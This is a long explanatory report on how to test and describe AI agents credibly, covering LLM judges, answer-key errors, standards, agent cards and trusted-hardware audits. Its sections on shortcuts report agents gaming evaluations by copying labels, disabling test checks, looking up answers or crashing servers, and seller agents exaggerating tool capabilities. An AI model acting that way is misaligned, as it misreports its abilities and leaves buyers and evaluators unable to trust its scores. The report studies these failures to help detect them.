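*Automating ML for Science* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to improve published scientific models, shows what following the checklist involves. A pilot study exposed shortcuts, which the final version closes. The working agent cannot reach the test data, and a separate agent computes the score with a standard program. A third agent looks for cheating, and the researchers compared its judgments with those of human judges. The main checklist item still missing is a comparison with human researchers.

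### Judges and answer keys

Many benchmarks use a language model as the judge because writing a checking program for every task would take too long. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such judges are right. Nine graduate students labelled 931 runs by agents that operate Android phones, with two to four students per run. Six judging methods, each used with five models, graded the same runs. Their accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The best result came from a simple method that showed the judge up to 48 screenshots, and more elaborate methods did not reliably do better.

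The human labels aren't perfect either. Two students gave the same verdict 88.4% of the time before discussing their disagreements. If their errors were independent, that rate is consistent with each student being right about 94% of the time.

Wang and colleagues warn that a judge that gets 10% to 15% of runs wrong can change the ranking of agents substantially. They also found that one model tended to reject good work while another tended to accept bad work. This difference can matter more than accuracy. Suppose agent A has a true success rate of 70%, and its vendor can choose between two judges:

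| Judge | Right entries it passes | Wrong entries it passes | Accuracy on an even mix | Score it gives agent A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 98% | 20% | 89% | 75% |
| Strict | 80% | 2% | 89% | 57% |

The judges are equally accurate on an even mix of right and wrong entries, but their scores for agent A differ by 18 points. A vendor can correct for this by grading a sample of entries by hand to find the share of right entries that the judge passes, s, and the share of wrong ones, f. Then:

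true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

Both judges' corrected scores are then 70%. The correction adds uncertainty because s and f are estimates. With 200 invoices and a hand-graded sample of 100 right and 100 wrong entries, the lenient judge's corrected score has an interval of about ±8.7 points, compared with ±6.4 for a perfect grader. The hand-graded sample has to come from the agent under test, since a judge may miss one agent's mistakes more often than another's.

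A benchmark's reference answers can also be wrong. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that such mistakes in BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, significantly affect how accurately it measures performance.

Errors in the answer key matter more as agents improve. Suppose a firm's old ledger serves as the key and 2% of its entries are wrong. An agent that never makes a mistake then scores 98%, and all of its recorded failures are errors in the ledger. For an agent that is right 70% of the time, ledger errors cause fewer than one in twenty recorded failures. A vendor whose agent scores above 95% should therefore read every failure before publishing the score.

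### Scores raised by shortcuts

The census experiment was a trial for a larger study. Chen and colleagues adapted 34 tasks from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, and gave each a public set of labelled examples and a hidden set. Thirteen agents attempted every task three times, in up to 30 rounds. After each round, a simulated user reported the public score and asked for a better one.

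In 403 of the 1,326 runs, or 30%, the agent raised the public score at least once with a shortcut that didn't carry over to the hidden examples. This happened on all 34 tasks and with 12 of the 13 agents. In most cases the agent copied the labels into its predictions or trained on them. The rate was 61% for GPT models and 27% for Claude models, and two of the GPT models took shortcuts in more than 90% of their runs.

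One of these was GPT-5.4, at 97%, but it ranked only slightly above the middle of the group on the hidden examples. Many GPT runs stopped soon after reaching a perfect public score, which left little time for real improvement. A profile based on public scores would have greatly overstated these agents' abilities.

Chen and colleagues also report that stronger agents take more shortcuts, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds. The correlation is based on 13 models from four families. The Llama models and DeepSeek R1, which are older, rarely took shortcuts, so the correlation may partly reflect differences between developers.

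The instructions had a large effect. When the user applied stronger pressure, the first shortcut came at round 4 on average instead of round 20. In a separate test, adding an explicit ban on shortcuts, which the standard instructions lacked, cut the share of runs with a shortcut from 100% to 8.3%. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from asking for a higher number without saying how the agent may get it. In the flight-delay experiment, where the rules were written down and nobody pressed for more, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found violations in only 3% of runs.

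The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, also searched the logs of its past evaluations for cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman distinguish cases where an agent finds the solution somewhere it shouldn't from cases where it exploits the grader. Some agents searched the internet for answers to security puzzles. Others looked up newer versions of the software they were supposed to fix, switched off the checks in a test, or crashed a server instead of breaking into it.

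Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on security tasks with explicit rules. All five tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite two more measurements, one by the evaluator METR and one from DeltaML-Bench, where agents try to improve published machine-learning results.

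| Test | Rate | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, CAISI's logs | 0.1% | Success by looking up newer code |
| SWE-bench Verified, CAISI's logs | 0.2% | Success by switching off checks |
| Cybench (security puzzles), CAISI's logs | 0.3% | Success by finding answers online |
| One set of tasks, OpenAI's o3, METR | 4.3% | Attempts that exploited the scoring |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | 4.8% | Success by crashing the server |
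| Security tasks, GPT-5.4, AISI | 14.1% | Breaking or getting around the rules |
| DeltaML-Bench, worst group of agents | 47.9% | Exploiting the wording of the task |

These rates are not comparable because CAISI's are lower bounds that count only successful cheating, while AISI's includes attempts. They still show that a vendor can't infer the cheating rate on its own test from the rate on someone else's. Even a low rate can distort a score if each shortcut earns a lot of credit. METR found shortcuts in only 7 of 164 attempts, but counting those 7 as valid would have put o3 well above human experts.

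Reading a few logs is not enough to find rare cheating, as CAISI points out. A vendor that reads 50 logs at random has a 91% chance of seeing at least one case if an agent cheats in 4.8% of runs, but only a 14% chance if it cheats in 0.3%. CAISI therefore has language models read the logs. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes giving the reviewing model a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, examples of what does and doesn't count, and a category for anything new.

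A vendor that catches an agent taking shortcuts has to decide how to score those runs. Suppose agent A passes 700 of 1,000 runs, 48 of them by a shortcut. Its success rate is 70% if the vendor counts those 48 as passes, 68.5% if it discards them, and 65.2% if it counts them as failures. For a client who would reject such work, 65.2% is the right figure. A vendor that discards the 48 runs assumes that, without the shortcut, the agent would have passed them at the same rate as the others, but it may have taken the shortcut because the task was hard.

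### Tests the agent has seen before

A model may have read a benchmark's tasks and solutions during training, which is called contamination. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) asked models to name the file containing a software bug from the bug's description alone, without seeing the code. The best accuracy was 76% on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on projects that are not in SWE-bench. Memorization is a likely reason for the gap, though file names may also be easier to guess in some projects. The experiment doesn't show how much contamination raises an agent's success rate, because finding the file is only one step in fixing a bug.

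Even without contamination, a vendor can fit an agent to a test by trying many versions and publishing the best one's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private model variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. Providers could see several variants' scores and choose which to publish.

When many versions are equally good, the one that scores highest benefits from luck, as does the top agent in a long list. Testing that version on invoices that were not used to choose it removes this bias.

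### Eight practices for a credible score

Each of these faults requires a specific step in testing or reporting. The closest official guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's members are public institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The table compares eight practices with the document's advice.

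| Practice | Problem it addresses | The network's advice |
|---|---|---|
| State the task population | Tasks unlike the client's | Define what the test measures and what it leaves out |
| Use held-out tasks | Contamination; choosing the best of many versions | Keep tuning and final test data separate; prefer private questions |
| Fix the configuration | A score that belongs to a different agent | Record the model version, provider, code version and settings |
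| Repeat runs | Chance | Run several trials per item, as the budget allows |
| Review the logs | Faulty tasks and graders; shortcuts | Read logs, and use language models for large numbers |
| Count rule-breaking runs | Shortcuts hidden in the score | Look for them and document problems; no published count |
| Publish failures | Grading errors that the vendor missed | Keep full logs and sort failures by type; no duty to publish |
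| Set a re-test date | Changes to the agent or its tasks | None |

The network's advice is more thorough on how to run a test than on what to tell a buyer, and interpreting the results is outside its scope. That explains most of the gaps in the lower half of the table. An evaluator can follow the guidance and still keep its logs private, but a buyer needs to know how many runs broke the rules to judge the score. Published failures also let outsiders find mistakes in the answer key. A vendor that handles confidential invoices could publish the type of each failure with a redacted example.

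Logs may also show that an agent suspects it is being tested. The International Network warns that a model's behaviour may change when something in its input suggests a test, and that such cues are unlikely in real use. It asks evaluators to report when a model says it suspects a test, though a model may recognise one without saying so.

Zhang and colleagues accept model comparisons that either test all the models in one named harness or test every model in several harnesses and report how much the harness matters. A vendor that sells one agent doesn't need either kind of comparison, but it should name its configuration and keep it the same for every run.

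The network's suggested split between tuning and test data would suit a small vendor badly. As a rule of thumb, it recommends using 70% to 80% of items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test, though it adds that the absolute number of tuning items matters more than the percentages. With 400 invoices, testing agent A on 100 gives an interval of ±9 points, while tuning on 100 and testing on 300 gives ±5.2.

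### NIST's guidance and other standards

The network built its advice on a NIST document, AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. According to CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST released an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The draft's three parts cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting results. Its practices are voluntary. The network's guidance still linked to this draft in July, and NIST does not seem to have published a final version.

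AI 800-2 is closer to what a profile needs than the International Network's document, because it covers agents and reporting. The network formally excludes agent tests from its scope, although it says many of its practices apply to them. For other parts of agent testing, such as harness design and isolation of the test environment, it refers evaluators to AI 800-2, a protocol from METR, and the papers by Rabanser et al. and Zhu et al.

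NIST started two related projects in the summer of 2026. The draft of AI 200-2 sets out a four-stage method for organisations building their own tests of AI systems. Comments closed on 6 October, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The method suits a firm that wants to test agents on its own invoices, but two firms that follow it could produce scores that can't be compared.

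The other project tests models on data that their developers have never seen, which addresses contamination directly. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported its launch in July. The project will begin with models that process images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, so an agent vendor can't yet use it to get an independent score for invoice entry. None of these documents is a finished standard for testing agents.

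### What a small provider can afford

The International Network considers it an open question which steps an evaluator with little money should put first. Most of the steps on the list would take agent A's vendor only some time: stating the task population, naming the configuration, publishing failures, setting a re-test date and running an empty answer through the grader.

Suppose the vendor has 500 old invoices and pays at most $0.10 per run. It could use 100 for tuning and run the agent once on each of the other 400, which would cost at most $40 and give an interval of ±4.5 points. Four more runs on 50 of those invoices would cost at most $20 and give a rough idea of consistency. A clerk could check all 120 or so failures and a random 60 of the successes in six hours, at two minutes each. A language model could scan all 600 logs for shortcuts.

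The 400 invoices won't stay unseen for long if the vendor tests every release on them and keeps the versions that score best. But its clients receive new invoices every month, and a model can't have seen an invoice newer than its training data. The vendor could replace part of the set with these before each full re-test, if its clients agree.

Between full tests, it can check each release on a fixed set of about 140 invoices. Running the set once before and once after a change would reveal a 10-point drop about 80% of the time, and the new runs would cost $14. A smaller drop could go unnoticed until the next full test.

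Costs rise quickly for longer tasks. One round of SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars, and Chen and colleagues spent at least $18,600 on model use in their study. A small provider of coding agents should cut repeated runs before it cuts tasks, since extra tasks narrow the interval more. Even if it can afford only 50 runs, it should keep reading the logs, which are few enough at that size to read in full.

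A small provider can't supply an independent test on tasks it has never seen, because someone else has to write, keep and grade them. It also can't easily pay experts to attempt the same tasks for comparison. Its profile should state that the provider chose the tasks and graded the results itself, and a buyer with high stakes should run its own trial before relying on the score.

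## How accurate agents' descriptions of themselves are

A vendor that writes its own profile can report a better result than it got. If buyers can't check the claim, overstating carries no penalty and vendors gain nothing by being honest. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed how this can ruin a market for used cars, where sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies his argument to agents.

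Suppose a correct invoice entry is worth 10 cents to a firm and a wrong one is worth nothing. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time is worth 9 cents per invoice, and one that succeeds 60% of the time is worth 6. If the two kinds are equally common and both advertise 90%, a firm that can't tell them apart will pay at most 7.5 cents. A vendor whose 90% agent costs 8 cents per invoice to run will withdraw it or replace it with something cheaper. Only the weaker agents remain, and the price falls to 6 cents.

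Better wording can't stop vendors from overstating what their agents can do. If buyers trusted one kind of advertisement more than another, every vendor could switch to it for free, and buyers could no longer use it to tell which vendors were honest. Mittal shows that overstating stops being profitable only when keeping up the false claim costs more than it earns, which is 3 cents per invoice in this example. Vendors in the paper's simulation become honest at exactly that point, but only because they follow this rule, so the simulation isn't evidence about real markets.

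The incentive to overstate an agent's abilities is weaker when buyers come back. A firm that sends an agent a thousand invoices will probably notice if 40% of the entries are wrong. The incentive is strongest on one-off jobs, or when errors take a long time to discover.

### Warranties, deposits and payment by result

Suppose the firm pays 10 cents for each correct entry and nothing for a wrong one. The better agent then earns 9 cents per invoice on average and the weaker one 6, whatever their vendors advertise. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes paying agents this way, with the fee held in escrow until an evaluation succeeds. Some agents already use escrow. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of agents registered under ERC-8004, describes a contract that holds the client's money and then passes it to the provider, minus fees for the platform and the evaluator.

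Withholding a 10-cent fee is little help if a wrong entry takes $3 of a clerk's time to find and correct. A warranty could cover that cost by making the vendor pay $3 for every wrong entry. The vendor would then pay an average of 30 cents per invoice at a 90% success rate and $1.20 at 60%. If it advertises 90% and adds 30 cents to its price to cover the warranty, but its agent only manages 60%, it would lose an average of 90 cents per invoice on the warranty.

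The client also needs to know that the vendor can pay. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), the provider deposits money in advance, software records what the agent does, and verifiers decide on claims. The initial deposit only has to cover one payout, so it could run out quickly. The paper's five example promises are about conduct, such as never paying a merchant outside an approved list. Software can check a promise like that against a log, but it can't check whether an invoice was entered correctly unless somebody knows the right answer.

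All of these remedies depend on somebody noticing the error and proving it. If the firm notices only one wrong entry in four, the weaker vendor's warranty costs fall from $1.20 to 30 cents per invoice, the same amount it added to its price. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) says that fraud or negligence is often impossible to prove in markets for expert services. Clients can also reject good work to avoid paying for it.

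*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) proposes a penalty based only on buyers' complaints, so the platform doesn't have to establish which claims are true. In tests with language models as merchants, buyers did much better than when fabricated claims went unpunished, and honest sellers lost nothing. However, the penalty doesn't cover errors that buyers never notice.

### What a survey of agent cards found

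Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, searched 36.1 million domains for A2A agent cards and found 310 valid ones, or about one per 116,000 domains. The true number is probably higher, because the search would miss cards in private directories. It also accepted only cards with all eight fields that version 1.0 requires, so it may have discarded some older ones.

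Two people independently labelled each card benign, suspicious or malicious, then settled their ten disagreements by discussion. The final count was 282 benign, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious. The labellers judged only the text and nobody ran the agents, so agent A's card would count as benign even though the agent gets most foreign invoices wrong. The survey suggests that openly manipulative cards are still rare, but it can't show how many of the 310 descriptions are accurate.

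The two labellers agreed on 96.8% of cards, but this figure also makes the line between benign and suspicious look clearer than it is. Most cards are plainly harmless, so two people who used each label as often as the labellers did, but at random, would agree 84% of the time. At least one labeller called 32 cards suspicious, and both did for 22 of them.

The labelling criteria treat unsupported performance figures, such as "94.7% accuracy", as a possible attempt to manipulate rankings. The card has no standard field for a success rate, so agent A's vendor might put the agent's 70% success rate in the description, where it could look suspicious even if the vendor is honest.

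Guirao Aguilera and colleagues then had nine language models judge the same cards. The table counts suspicious and malicious cards together as untrustworthy.

| Model | Untrustworthy cards flagged (of 28) | Benign cards flagged (of 282) | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 23 | 2 | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 14 | 5.0% |
| Mistral Nemo | 27 | 42 | 14.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 24 | 48 | 17.0% |
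| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 | 73 | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28 | 80 | 28.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 27 | 124 | 44.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 129 | 45.7% |
| Phi-4 | 28 | 131 | 46.5% |

There were only 28 untrustworthy cards, so the differences in how many each model caught could be due to chance. The differences in false alarms are far too large to be explained that way. An orchestrator that used Phi-4 as a filter would reject nearly half of the benign cards.

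The paper ranks GPT-5.5 as the most accurate judge, but it also counts calling a suspicious card malicious as an error. When judged only on whether to accept or reject each card, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was right on 97.7% of the cards and GPT-5.5 on 94.5%. Accepting every card would be right 91% of the time, but all 28 untrustworthy cards would be accepted.

In a more controlled test, the researchers added manipulations to 60 real benign cards to produce 600 altered ones. The best model flagged 97% of the altered cards and only one of the originals. On 260 invented cards, the nine models' detection rates ranged from 25.8% to 92.3%.

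A filter like this can catch manipulative wording, but reading the description would not reveal that agent A fails on foreign invoices. For tools, a registry can also compare the description with the code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends requiring the two to be consistent before publication. Measuring an agent's success rate requires running the agent, because the rate isn't written in its code.

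### How much wording affects the choice

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered language models two identical tools and edited the description of one. The most effective single addition made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use the edited tool more than seven times as often as the unedited one, and a combination of edits raised the ratio to more than eleven. Other edits, such as a more professional tone, made almost no difference across the ten models tested.

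The order of the tools also mattered. When the two descriptions were also identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the tool listed first on 80% of requests and the second on 14%.

These experiments show how models break ties, because the tools were identical and the choice between them didn't matter to the user. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) also tested tools that differed. One model chose a tool whose numeric limit was too small 16% of the time without praise in the description and 51% of the time with it. Praise never drew choices towards a tool with the wrong coverage, so the models may overlook a small mismatch more easily than an obvious one. This comparison was not part of the original plan, so it needs repeating. Warning the models about sales language helped only one of five.

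*BiasBusters* (2025) found that promotional wording had little consistent influence on which tool a model chose, although corrupting the descriptions and parameters shifted about 45% of Gemini's choices. Faghih and colleagues' results on wording differ, possibly because they looked for edits that would get a tool chosen, while ordinary promotional wording is milder.

Descriptions can also sway a choice between agents. In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to pick one of six agents and told it that all six had the same capability, speed and cost. Only a two-sentence description of each agent's personality differed. The model picked the open-minded agent in all 30 trials with creative tasks and the conscientious one in 29 of 30 with planning tasks. It never picked the agreeable one in 375 trials. A measured success rate might outweigh such descriptions,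 but the experiment didn't include one.

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents could answer astronomy questions themselves or pass them to a specialist model that was weaker than they were. They rarely declined to use the specialist. An orchestrator with the same habit could choose an agent labelled "invoice specialist" over a more accurate general one.

### When agents write the descriptions

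Vendors can also let agents write their listings. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten real tools that fetch data from Amazon and ten that fetch it from Instagram. The researchers first ran every tool to find out which of its platform's 360 questions it could answer. Each tool then had a seller agent, which could rewrite the tool's description before each of 19 rounds and was instructed only to get the tool chosen more often. Buyer agents saw only the descriptions.

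Five models took turns as the sellers, and with each one the descriptions came to include claims about data that the tools failed to return for most products or accounts. On Amazon, the vendors' original descriptions contained an average of 0.4 such claims. The average rose to between 0.9 and 1.6 with four of the models and to 5.6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The smaller exaggerations did buyers little harm. Under those four models, buyers' success rose in 11 of 16 markets and never ended more than seven points below its starting level. The new descriptions named more of the data each tool actually returned, which helped buyers tell the capable tools apart.

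With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sellers copied the most popular descriptions until the tools looked alike, and buyers then mostly took whichever tool came first in the list. The buyers' success rate on Amazon fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% that random choice would give. The best tool's share of choices fell from about 63% to 11%. One tool couldn't answer any of the questions, but buyers chose it in rounds when its description presented it as a source of product data.

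Akerlof's argument predicts a collapse like this whichever model writes the descriptions, but it happened with only one of the five models. The other four had the same incentive and mostly stayed close to what their tools returned. In a shorter rerun, the Gemini sellers exaggerated only mildly when given one added sentence of instruction to claim only what their tool returns, but vendors have no obligation to include that sentence.

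Real markets could turn out better or worse than the experiment, in which buyers had no memory of earlier purchases and all ten sellers in a market used the same model.

Tang and colleagues suggest that platforms publish each tool's description alongside a record of what the tool has actually returned. Vendors of good tools would gain from the comparison, and buyers could be suspicious of any vendor that withheld its record.

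### Agents' forecasts of their own success

An agent may also misdescribe itself because it is wrong about what it can do. If agents could forecast their own success accurately, an orchestrator could ask them whether they could do a task. Early results were mixed. Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but models trained to predict which questions they could answer were less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

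Like confidence ratings, forecasts can have good calibration but poor discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose agent A is about to enter ten invoices and will get seven right. The table compares two sets of forecasts. Ties count as half in the AUC.

| Forecasts | Average forecast | Actual success rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for every invoice | 70% | 70% | 0.5 |
| 95% for the seven it will get right, 85% for the other three | 92% | 70% | 1 |

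The varied forecasts are 22 percentage points too high on average, but they separate successes from failures perfectly. After a few results, an orchestrator could learn to treat 85% as a warning. It needs this separation, called discrimination, to decide which of agent A's entries a clerk should check. To choose between agents A and B, it needs their forecasts to be well calibrated, or at least equally overconfident.

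Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve.

In one experiment, each model could accept or decline a series of nine contracts that paid $1 for a solved task and cost $1 for a failure. Each model could solve about half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. After a few contracts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut back to accepting about half of them and began to make money, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned about zero. Sonnet had not become better at telling which tasks it could solve, so its profit came from greater caution. All the models made roughly rational decisions given their own forecasts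 of success, so better forecasts would have earned them more.

Working on a task didn't reliably improve models' forecasts of whether they would succeed. On SWE-bench Verified, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new forecast after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only four of the ten models were significantly better at distinguishing their successes from their failures after finishing than after the first step.

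In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested later models on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A separate agent built on the same model made each forecast, either by studying the task and the code before the attempt or by reviewing the finished work.

| Model | Actual success rate | Average forecast after the attempt | AUC before the attempt | AUC after the attempt |
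|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Before the attempt, Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts of its own success averaged 99%, but it succeeded least often. An orchestrator that picked the agent with the highest forecast would therefore have chosen it. None of the AUC figures is far above 0.5, the score expected from guessing. They are uncertain by about 0.13 either way, so it isn't clear that early forecasts are better than late ones.

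Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs made its forecasts less overconfident. For GPT-5.2 Codex, though, it lowered the forecasts about equally for successes and failures, so they were no better at distinguishing the two. The instruction reduced the calibration error, which is the average gap between forecasts and actual success rates, from 0.42 to 0.30. A standard statistical correction reduced it to 0.01. But when the AUC is only 0.58, most of the corrected forecasts must lie close to 35%, so an orchestrator would learn little more from them than from the agent's overall success rate.

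A high AUC can also be less useful than it looks, because it may only show that an agent's confidence is lower on hard tasks. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested two small agents in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Early in a run, the agents' confidence separated easy tasks from hard ones well (AUC of about 0.83), but it barely separated successful from failed runs at the same task (0.61 for one agent and 0.46 for the other).

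An agent like that could warn an orchestrator about the foreign invoices that agent A tends to get wrong, but not about the original agent B's random errors. The orchestrator may not need the agent's help to identify hard tasks, since methods like Ge and colleagues' estimate difficulty before any run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that a predictor that uses only the task's properties can do about as well on SWE-bench Verified as systems that monitor the agent as it runs.

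### Whether newer models forecast better

Some newer models are much better calibrated, but the evidence on discrimination is mixed. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared four models' stated confidence with their results. In three sets of results, the calibration error was 0.23 to 0.26 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.11 to 0.14 for the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 0.04 to 0.06 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 3.5 Flash also discriminated better than Gemini 2.5 Flash in two of the three sets, but its AUC was lower in the third (0.59 compared with 0.69). Rabanser and colleagues also found that newer models were better calibrated on GAIA but no better at discrimination. On the short programming tasks, Barkan and colleagues found that more capable Claude models did better on both measures, while Llama and GPT models showed no trend.

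As with the Brier score, part of the gain in calibration may come from higher success rates. A model that always forecasts 90% is 50 points too high if it succeeds 40% of the time. If a later version succeeds 90% of the time, the same forecast is perfectly calibrated, even though the model is no better at predicting when it will fail. Overconfidence could then return on harder tasks.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* found that agents on long, specialised tasks still overestimated their scores on average, though giving them more information helped. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of getting agents to state their confidence, and all three gave figures that were too high. It concluded that such figures can help rank tasks by risk but need correcting before anyone treats them as probabilities.

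An orchestrator can correct an agent's forecasts for overconfidence once it has compared enough of them with the agent's results, but it has to start again when the agent's configuration changes. It shouldn't choose between two agents by their forecasts until it has corrected both sets, because the agent with the higher forecast may just be more overconfident.

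## Proving that a reported result belongs to the agent on offer

Suppose agent A's vendor reports a success rate of 0.70 on 320 of an importer's invoices, and another firm wants to rely on that figure. Four things have to be true:

1. The vendor ran the test as stated, on all 320 invoices and under the conditions it describes.
2. It computed the score correctly from the results.
3. The configuration it tested is the one it now sells.
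4. The invoices in the test resemble the firm's own.

The figure can mislead the firm if any one of these fails. For example, a vendor could test agent A honestly with a strong model, publish the correct score, and then serve its customers with a cheaper model.

### Credentials from an independent tester

If the firm doesn't trust the vendor, somebody else can run the test and sign the result. AgentDID includes a procedure for this. The vendor registers an identifier for the agent on a blockchain and gives the agent a private key for signing its messages. The agent then sends a signed request to an issuer. In the design by Xu and colleagues, the issuer checks the agent's claims one at a time:

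1. It asks the vendor for a signed statement that the agent is its own.
2. It sends the agent a new prompt and looks for a watermark in the answer, a hidden pattern that shows which model wrote a text.
3. It sends a test query to each tool that the agent claims to have.
4. It runs a standard benchmark suited to the agent's declared field and records the score.

The issuer then signs a credential for each claim it has confirmed. When a client wants to see the credentials, it sends the agent a random number it has never used before. The agent returns the credentials with that number and signs the whole message, so an impostor can't reuse an old reply. The client checks the agent's signature and the issuer's, and confirms that it trusts this issuer, that the credentials name this agent, and that they haven't expired.

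Registration took about 15 seconds and would have cost $0.88 at average prices on the main Ethereum network. A full check, including a short probe task, took about 13.5 seconds, even with 50 pairs of agents checking each other at once. Testing would add to these figures. The prototype's issuer only fills in a template and signs it, and Xu and colleagues report no benchmark runs.

The client depends on the issuer for the first two links. That may be reasonable if the issuer has a reputation to protect, but a vendor that chooses and pays its own tester could look for a lenient one.

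The credential is much weaker evidence about the agent now on sale. It belongs to whoever holds the agent's private key, and the vendor can change the model, the prompt or the tools without changing the key. The issuer checks the watermark only when granting the credential, and an agent could pass by forwarding the single test prompt to the model it claims to use. A client could repeat the check on later replies, because detection requires only public information. But the four fields of an invoice entry are probably too short to carry a detectable watermark, and a watermark wouldn't show whether the vendor had changed the agent's prompt or removed a tool.

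An issuer can limit the damage by letting credentials expire or by revoking them. AgentDID has expiry dates but describes no way to revoke a credential early. AgentFacts has a revocation list, and Raskar and colleagues also propose credentials that last less than five minutes. If the issuer stops renewing such a credential, it expires within minutes. But the issuer would have to sign at least 288 of them a day for each agent and couldn't repeat the benchmark each time, so a newly signed credential could still report a months-old test result.

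### Tests inside trusted hardware

Trusted hardware can replace some of the trust in the tester. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and whose memory it encrypts. Even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change what runs there. Remote attestation lets somebody elsewhere confirm which software an enclave is running:

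1. The enclave starts from a software image, and the hardware computes hashes of the image and the firmware.
2. The enclave creates a new pair of keys. A secure chip signs the public key together with the hashes, using a secret key that nobody can extract from the chip.
3. The remote party checks the signature with the hardware maker's public key and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. If the image is open source, anyone can rebuild it to find the right hash.
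4. The remote party uses the enclave's public key to encrypt data that only this enclave can read.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used this procedure to test models. The vendor sends its encrypted model to the enclave, and an auditor sends the encrypted test code and data, so neither sees the other's material. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement that ties the score to hashes of the model, the code and the data.

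An enclave's attestation is good evidence that the test ran as stated and that the score came from the stated code, but it doesn't show that the code grades correctly. A do-nothing agent scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, and an enclave would attest to that score just as it would to a deserved one. A vendor could also repeat a test until it got a lucky result, unless the public log recorded every test that started.

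The design also checks the model that later serves clients. A client sends its prompt to an enclave, which loads the vendor's model and stops if the model's hash differs from the one in the audit. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links the model, the audit score, the prompt and the reply.

The prototype ran a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 for the same model on a graphics processor (GPU) without an enclave. The paper's lower figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with ordinary processors that were not running an enclave. The enclave itself only roughly doubled the cost, and Schnabl and colleagues expect a total overhead of as little as five times with GPUs that support enclaves.

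Memory limits forced Schnabl and colleagues to compress the model's weights to four bits each. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU, though part of this gap comes from a difference in context size. They suggest that a vendor could audit the compressed version as an approximation and sell the full one. But a 7.5-point gap is too large for the compressed model's score to substitute for the full model's, so the vendor should audit the version it sells.

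Clients also have to trust the hardware maker, which in this prototype is Amazon, which also runs the cloud. Researchers have broken the protection of several kinds of enclave, for example by manipulating how a processor addresses its memory. A vendor could run the same audit on hardware from several makers and let clients choose which to trust, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then expose the model.

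Schnabl and colleagues tested a model, not an agent. A vendor could put the harness in the enclave too, but the attestation wouldn't cover outside services. If agent A looks up exchange rates on a website, the website can change without affecting any hash. If the harness calls a model on another company's servers, the attestation doesn't cover the model either.

### TessIndex

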